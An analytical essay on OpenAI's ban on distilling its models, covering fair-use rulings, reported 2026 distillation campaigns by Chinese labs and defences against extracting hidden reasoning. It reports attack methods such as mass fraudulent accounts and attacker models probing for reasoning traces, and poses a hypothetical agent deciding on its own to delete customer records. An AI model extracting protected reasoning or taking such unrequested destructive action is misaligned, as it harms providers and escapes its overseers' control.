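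OpenAI responds to the copyright charge by arguing that training on publicly available internet material is fair use. If the courts agree, it did not need permission to use that material. OpenAI made this argument in January 2024, after The New York Times had sued it, and said that a model learns from text much as people do.

Fair use does not explain why DeepSeek should have needed permission, though. OpenAI probably has no copyright in its models' output, so copyright law gives it less reason to complain about DeepSeek than a novelist has to complain about OpenAI. Fair use also does not answer the charge about YouTube, because it is a defence to copyright infringement, not to breach of contract.

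The strongest defence of the clause is that OpenAI's customers agreed to it, whereas OpenAI had usually promised nothing to the writers whose work it copied. OpenAI can therefore consistently hold that anyone may learn from public text and that everyone must keep their promises.

This is a good answer to the copyright charge, provided DeepSeek made such a promise. If its employees opened accounts under false names, as the House committee believes, they accepted the clause and broke it. But if R1 got OpenAI's text only from web pages, OpenAI is complaining about roughly what it did to the newspapers.

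The same defence makes the YouTube charge worse, because a company that rests its case on keeping promises ought to have kept YouTube's terms too. Those terms may not have bound OpenAI, since it might never have accepted them if it collected the videos without logging in. Meta's contract claim against Bright Data failed on similar grounds. OpenAI could also argue that copyright law overrides YouTube's terms, but that is close to the argument Henderson and Lemley make against OpenAI's own clause.

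OpenAI can also say that customers who train rival models on its outputs are copying a competitor, whereas OpenAI learned from the public writing of people who mostly don't compete with it. Someone who explains fractions on a forum does not sell chatbots and loses little when ChatGPT learns to explain fractions. A company that trains a chatbot on ChatGPT's answers benefits from OpenAI's spending and may then take its customers. Stanford's $600 chatbot showed how large that benefit could be.

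How persuasive this argument is depends on whose text OpenAI copied. It is persuasive for the forum, but less so for a newspaper, because a reader who gets the news from ChatGPT may not visit the newspaper's site. It is hardly persuasive for YouTube, whose owner, Google, sells models that compete with OpenAI's. Although the videos belong mostly to the people who made them, Google set the terms that OpenAI reportedly ignored.

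OpenAI has a reasonable answer to the copyright charge but, if the reports about YouTube are right, no good answer to the contract charge. Even so, the contract charge may not help a customer in court. A defendant can sometimes defeat a claim by showing that the claimant has "unclean hands", but the misconduct normally has to concern the matter in dispute, and OpenAI's use of YouTube's videos has little to do with a customer's use of the API.

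### The fair-use rulings

The copyright charge depends on how the courts rule on AI training, which they have begun to do. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Thomson Reuters' 2025 win against ROSS Intelligence, the maker of the legal search tool. It was the first US appeals court to decide whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

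Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the three judges that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The judges held that the summaries were creative enough for copyright protection, and that ROSS's use was not fair because it "aspired to be a direct competitor" and used the material for a very similar purpose. The question was hard enough that the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, changed his mind. In 2023 he had largely refused to decide the case without a trial, as Jenner & Block noted.

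The decision helps OpenAI's moral argument against DeepSeek, since the judges gave weight to whether the copier meant to compete with the party it copied. But newspapers are suing OpenAI too, and they can say that ChatGPT competes with them. Madigan (2026) draws that lesson in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners.

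Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision from the other side, arguing that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a form of words if there are very few ways to express the idea. The objection has some force for a one-sentence summary of a point of law, but it would help OpenAI much less, because OpenAI has trained on novels and newspaper articles.

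Madigan's warning may go too far, because the court distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, as The Rio Times noted in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). The ruling also does not bind the federal court in New York that is hearing the main cases against OpenAI.

Two California judges had ruled more favorably for AI companies in June 2025. William Alsup, who had earlier rejected X's claims against Bright Data, found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but said that such copying would often be illegal, largely because a flood of machine-written text could harm the market for human work.

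The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to another Authors Alliance article, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. If OpenAI won on fair use, that would largely defeat the copyright charge, at least legally, but would not affect the charge about YouTube's terms.

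## 2026: account bans, technical defences and appeals to government

In 2025 OpenAI mainly complained that a competitor had copied its work. During 2026 it increasingly argued that distillation is also dangerous because it spreads hazardous abilities and helps China.

OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on China again on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs and said it had detected new, disguised ways of getting round its defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Alongside this commercial complaint, the letter raised national security risks, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* noted. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, opens with a section on why distillation is a safety issue.

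### Anthropic's accusations and the Moonshot case

Eleven days after OpenAI's letter, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation. It said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Anthropic said it linked one campaign to Moonshot because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that it checked the timing of another against MiniMax's published product plans.

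Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all decided that the Chinese companies were breaking their terms of service, because those companies wanted to train direct competitors. Toner (2026) called this "a contractual violation". So although OpenAI now also talks about safety, its legal complaint still rests on the clause and similar terms.

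On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign to distil its models. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as systematically taking a model's answers or reasoning without permission to build or improve a different model. The people behind the campaign wanted reasoning traces, which OpenAI hides from users. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed a little activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 requests from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation completely.

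The 16,000 requests were attempts, and OpenAI has not said how many succeeded. They averaged about four per user, compared with more than 600 exchanges per account in Anthropic's figures. Spreading requests across so many accounts makes each one look ordinary, so OpenAI had to recognise the group as a whole.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of distilling on a wide scale to improve its own models. This accusation is stronger than the attribution Johnson describes, which covers only the core cluster.

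Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI told him it would not share more "for security reasons". This is plausible, since a distiller who knows which clue exposed it can remove that clue next time. But Anthropic described the kinds of clues it had used, and OpenAI could probably have done the same. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and reported no reply.

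### Bans and technical defences

OpenAI now bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for coordinated distillation, and the number rose sharply in the summer of 2026. These figures come from its November report, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covered in *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI looks for links between accounts and closes whole networks at once. It aims to make distillers collect less, pay more and take longer, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

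The number of bans is a poor measure of success. Johnson reports that Chinese companies buy accounts by the thousand on black and grey markets, so the number could be high because OpenAI is catching more distillers or because the same ones keep coming back. Closing an account also doesn't remove the answers its owner has already saved.

OpenAI's tests of its technical defences are more informative. It had six AI models act as attackers, adapting their approach as they went and seeing only what an outside user would see. GPT-6 Astra, released in September with its original defences, revealed its reasoning from earlier questions in 54.0% of attempts on average. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, did so in 0.2%. The rate for reasoning about the current question fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

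The improvement is so large that the defences almost certainly work against attacks like these. However, OpenAI ran the tests itself, and the two models differ in more than their defences. A skilled human team might also find a method that none of the six attackers tried. GPT-6 Astra's 54.0% is a reason for caution, because OpenAI released that model weeks after shutting down the July campaign.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports similar progress, estimating from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic also says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests and admits that it charges for requests it blocks. Even a 0.1% rate would mean 10,000 wrongly blocked requests in every 10 million legitimate ones. OpenAI's report gives no rate of wrongful blocking.

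The defences affect paying customers in other ways too. If a developer's program shortens or rewrites an earlier part of a conversation, OpenAI's newest models now discard the reasoning that came after it. Redoing it takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without changing it, or to use OpenAI's own tool for compressing long conversations.

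The blogger Andrew O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the reasoning at all. He points out that users pay for it and need it to supervise models that work on their own. Suppose a company asks a model to tidy a customer database, and partway through the model decides that deleting the old records would be quickest. An engineer reading the full trace could stop the model before it deletes them. A summary might omit the decision, in which case the engineer would learn of it only after the deletion.

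This is a good objection on safety grounds. O'Shei admits that reasoning traces are not completely reliable, but says they are often the first sign of trouble. Still, OpenAI was already hiding traces in 2024, so the November defences mostly enforce an old restriction. OpenAI could answer much of the objection by showing full traces to vetted customers, though any of them could then leak the traces.

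### The usage policies of November 2026

OpenAI's new usage policies took effect the day it published the report. They forbid people to use its models or their output to write training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data for a model meant as an alternative to OpenAI's. They also expressly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning. 日本時事新聞 reports that the rules apply to people who do this work for someone else and to people who train no model themselves.

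The new policies settle some of the arguments about the clause. A lawyer could have disputed whether ByteDance's use of GPT to annotate training data counted as using output to "develop" a competitor. The policies now list grading and data selection, which are closely related to annotation. They also cover a student hired to collect 100,000 ChatGPT answers for a start-up's rival chatbot. If the start-up itself has never accepted OpenAI's terms, the policies place no new restrictions on it.

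The policies also regulate services that resell direct access to OpenAI's models. Examples are model routers, which send each request to one of several companies' models, and AI gateways, which give developers a single connection to many models. OpenAI announced on 21 October that such services would need its review and approval from 20 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). These services must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and coordinate enforcement. An app that only builds a model into its own features, such as a travel website with a GPT-powered trip planner, does not need approval.

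Resellers can hide who is sending requests to OpenAI. If 500 people send requests through one reseller's account, OpenAI may see a single busy customer. A distiller banned by one reseller can also move to another. Under the new rules, a user banned by one approved service should be refused by the others, according to *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary from 虎嗅网.

The same commentary points to a commercial motive. Some resellers draw on pools of cheap accounts and charge 5% to 30% of OpenAI's official price, which takes sales from OpenAI. One reseller, b.ai, was founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun and has more than two million users. It lets them pay anonymously, so it would have to change its business or give up OpenAI's models. 虎嗅网 thinks OpenAI could destroy resellers but is licensing them because they reach customers it cannot easily serve and can watch for distillers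 on its behalf. Either motive would explain the approval rule, so the rule is weak evidence of which matters more to OpenAI.

### The safety argument

OpenAI argues that a copy can acquire a model's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders fix them, but it also helps criminals exploit them. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and runs separate programs that check their inputs and outputs. A distiller doesn't get those programs and can leave the refusals out of its training data. *Adversarial Distillation*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same argument.

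OpenAI supported this with an experiment. It had a model about as capable as Astra carry out programming and defensive security tasks, then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries of the reasoning that users can see and the other on the exact reasoning traces. OpenAI then gave both students light reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It tested them before and after this stage on two security benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known flaws in programs such as browsers.

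The scores depended on how much reasoning each student could do during the test, measured in tokens:

| Test | Stage | Reasoning allowed | Trained on summaries | Trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | Maximum, about 520,000 tokens | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | Maximum | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | Maximum | 26.2% | 36.0% |
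| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | Maximum | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

With the maximum allowance for reasoning, exact traces were clearly more useful than summaries. The students were trained only on programming and defensive work, yet the one given exact traces was better at exploiting flaws. This supports OpenAI's decision to guard the traces, since a model can learn a skill that attackers want even from records of harmless work. However, the advantage disappeared when the students had less room to reason, and OpenAI used only one student model, though it says it will try others.

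The experiment gives weaker support to the wider claim about distillation. The published results compare two distilled students but include no score for the same model before either kind of training, so readers cannot tell how much of their ability came from the teacher. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries scored about three-quarters as high as the other on ExploitBench and four-fifths as high on SEC-bench Pro. Hiding the traces protects little if most of that performance came from the summaries, and the student needed the teacher less than OpenAI fears if most of it came from reinforcement learning.

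OpenAI's scores also measure only what the student models could do, not their safeguards. The safety argument requires that a distilled model also be more likely to help users do harm. That is likely when a developer releases an open-weight model, because users can train away any refusals it has. But a company could distil an OpenAI model and then add good safeguards of its own.

This also makes safety an awkward justification for the clause. A hobbyist who distils a model that only finds security flaws, and gives it away with no protections, might be releasing something dangerous but could argue that it does not compete with OpenAI. A rival chatbot would clearly break the clause even if it had excellent protections. A rule written for safety would depend on what the student model can do and how its developer controls it, not on whose customers it might take. The new ban on extracting reasoning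 fits the safety argument better, because it applies whether or not the extractor is a competitor.

### Doubts about the threat

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks the alarm about distillation is overdone. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, he calls it an industry-standard technique and says that using closed APIs for it has always been a grey area. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and Ai2's Olmo models are distilled from both open and closed models. Strict enforcement could make Lambert's work harder, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he is open about what Ai2 does.

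Lambert also holds that public research shows little effect from distillation. Alpaca's success is consistent with this view, because Alpaca started from a weak model, and a company whose model is already close to the best has less to learn from a rival's answers. OpenAI's experiment does not refute Lambert, because it had no undistilled student to compare against and so cannot show the size of the effect. But it suggests that exact traces could be much more useful than the ordinary answers most outside researchers can get.

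Even effective distillation might be good for users. If 1,000 firms each pay $40 a month for a leading model and switch to an equally useful distilled rival for $15, they save $25,000 a month between them. But suppose the lost sales stop the original company from building its next model, which would have been worth an extra $30 a month to each firm after subtracting its price. The firms would then miss out on $30,000 a month, which is $5,000 more than they save.

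The result depends on how much investment copying discourages and how soon the copies arrive. If a copy appears only after the original developer has recovered its costs, users get both the new model and a cheap copy. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about two months of each other despite the distillation it reports, so copying has evidently not stopped it from investing. Defences that only slow distillers down might suit users best.

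### What the US government has done

The White House took up the labs' complaint in April 2026. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote in a memo that campaigns based mainly in China were using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to extract abilities from American models, as ASIS International reported. In September, three US security agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned about six Chinese companies. The agencies advised AI companies to improve detection, share intelligence and alter a model's responses when they suspect malicious distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

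China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations on 9 September, saying that they had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique. The ministry is right about the technique. In a June report, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists adversarial distillation among the ways China could catch up, but also notes that many developers distil models legitimately and that OpenAI sells tools for it. The dispute is about distilling models without permission. The ministry made its statement three weeks before OpenAI accused Moonshot, so it was not responding to that accusation.

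In April, Toner testified about distillation before a Senate committee and Mahmood before a House committee. In its November report, OpenAI supports tighter export controls on chips and a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract abilities from American models. 新智元 lists three bills that OpenAI backs, including the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act.

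To recover money from Moonshot under the clause, OpenAI would have to show that Moonshot or its agents had accepted the terms, prove a loss and collect the award from a company in China. The government could impose sanctions without any of these steps. Chip controls work less directly, by making it harder for a Chinese company to train and run a model, whatever data it has.

In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Tom Uren (2026) doubts that the United States can stop distillation. The record so far supports him. Anthropic exposed three companies in February, and says a fourth, Alibaba, ran the largest known campaign against it between 22 April and 5 June. If so, neither publicity nor a White House memo seems to have deterred Alibaba. The technical defences of October and November may work better, but they are too recent to judge.

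### Lawsuits and American rivals

Henderson and Lemley knew of no AI company that had sued to enforce such terms by December 2024. Johnson's article on the July campaign and 日本時事新聞's article on the November report describe bans, technical fixes and lobbying by OpenAI, but neither mentions a lawsuit. It is unclear whether OpenAI has sued anyone over distillation. OpenAI would have reasons not to sue, since a court could rule the clause unenforceable and a ban takes effect immediately.

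It is also unclear whether OpenAI treats American rivals as it treats Chinese ones. During a trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk began by saying that AI companies generally do this, and Lambert concludes from the proceedings that xAI had done so. Yet Mahmood lists xAI among the American companies that accuse Chinese ones of breaching their terms by distilling their models.

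OpenAI has named DeepSeek and Moonshot in public reports and letters to Congress. It is not established whether OpenAI closed any xAI accounts or took other action against the company. If it was more lenient with xAI, national security might be the reason, but the clause itself applies equally to competitors in Beijing and California.
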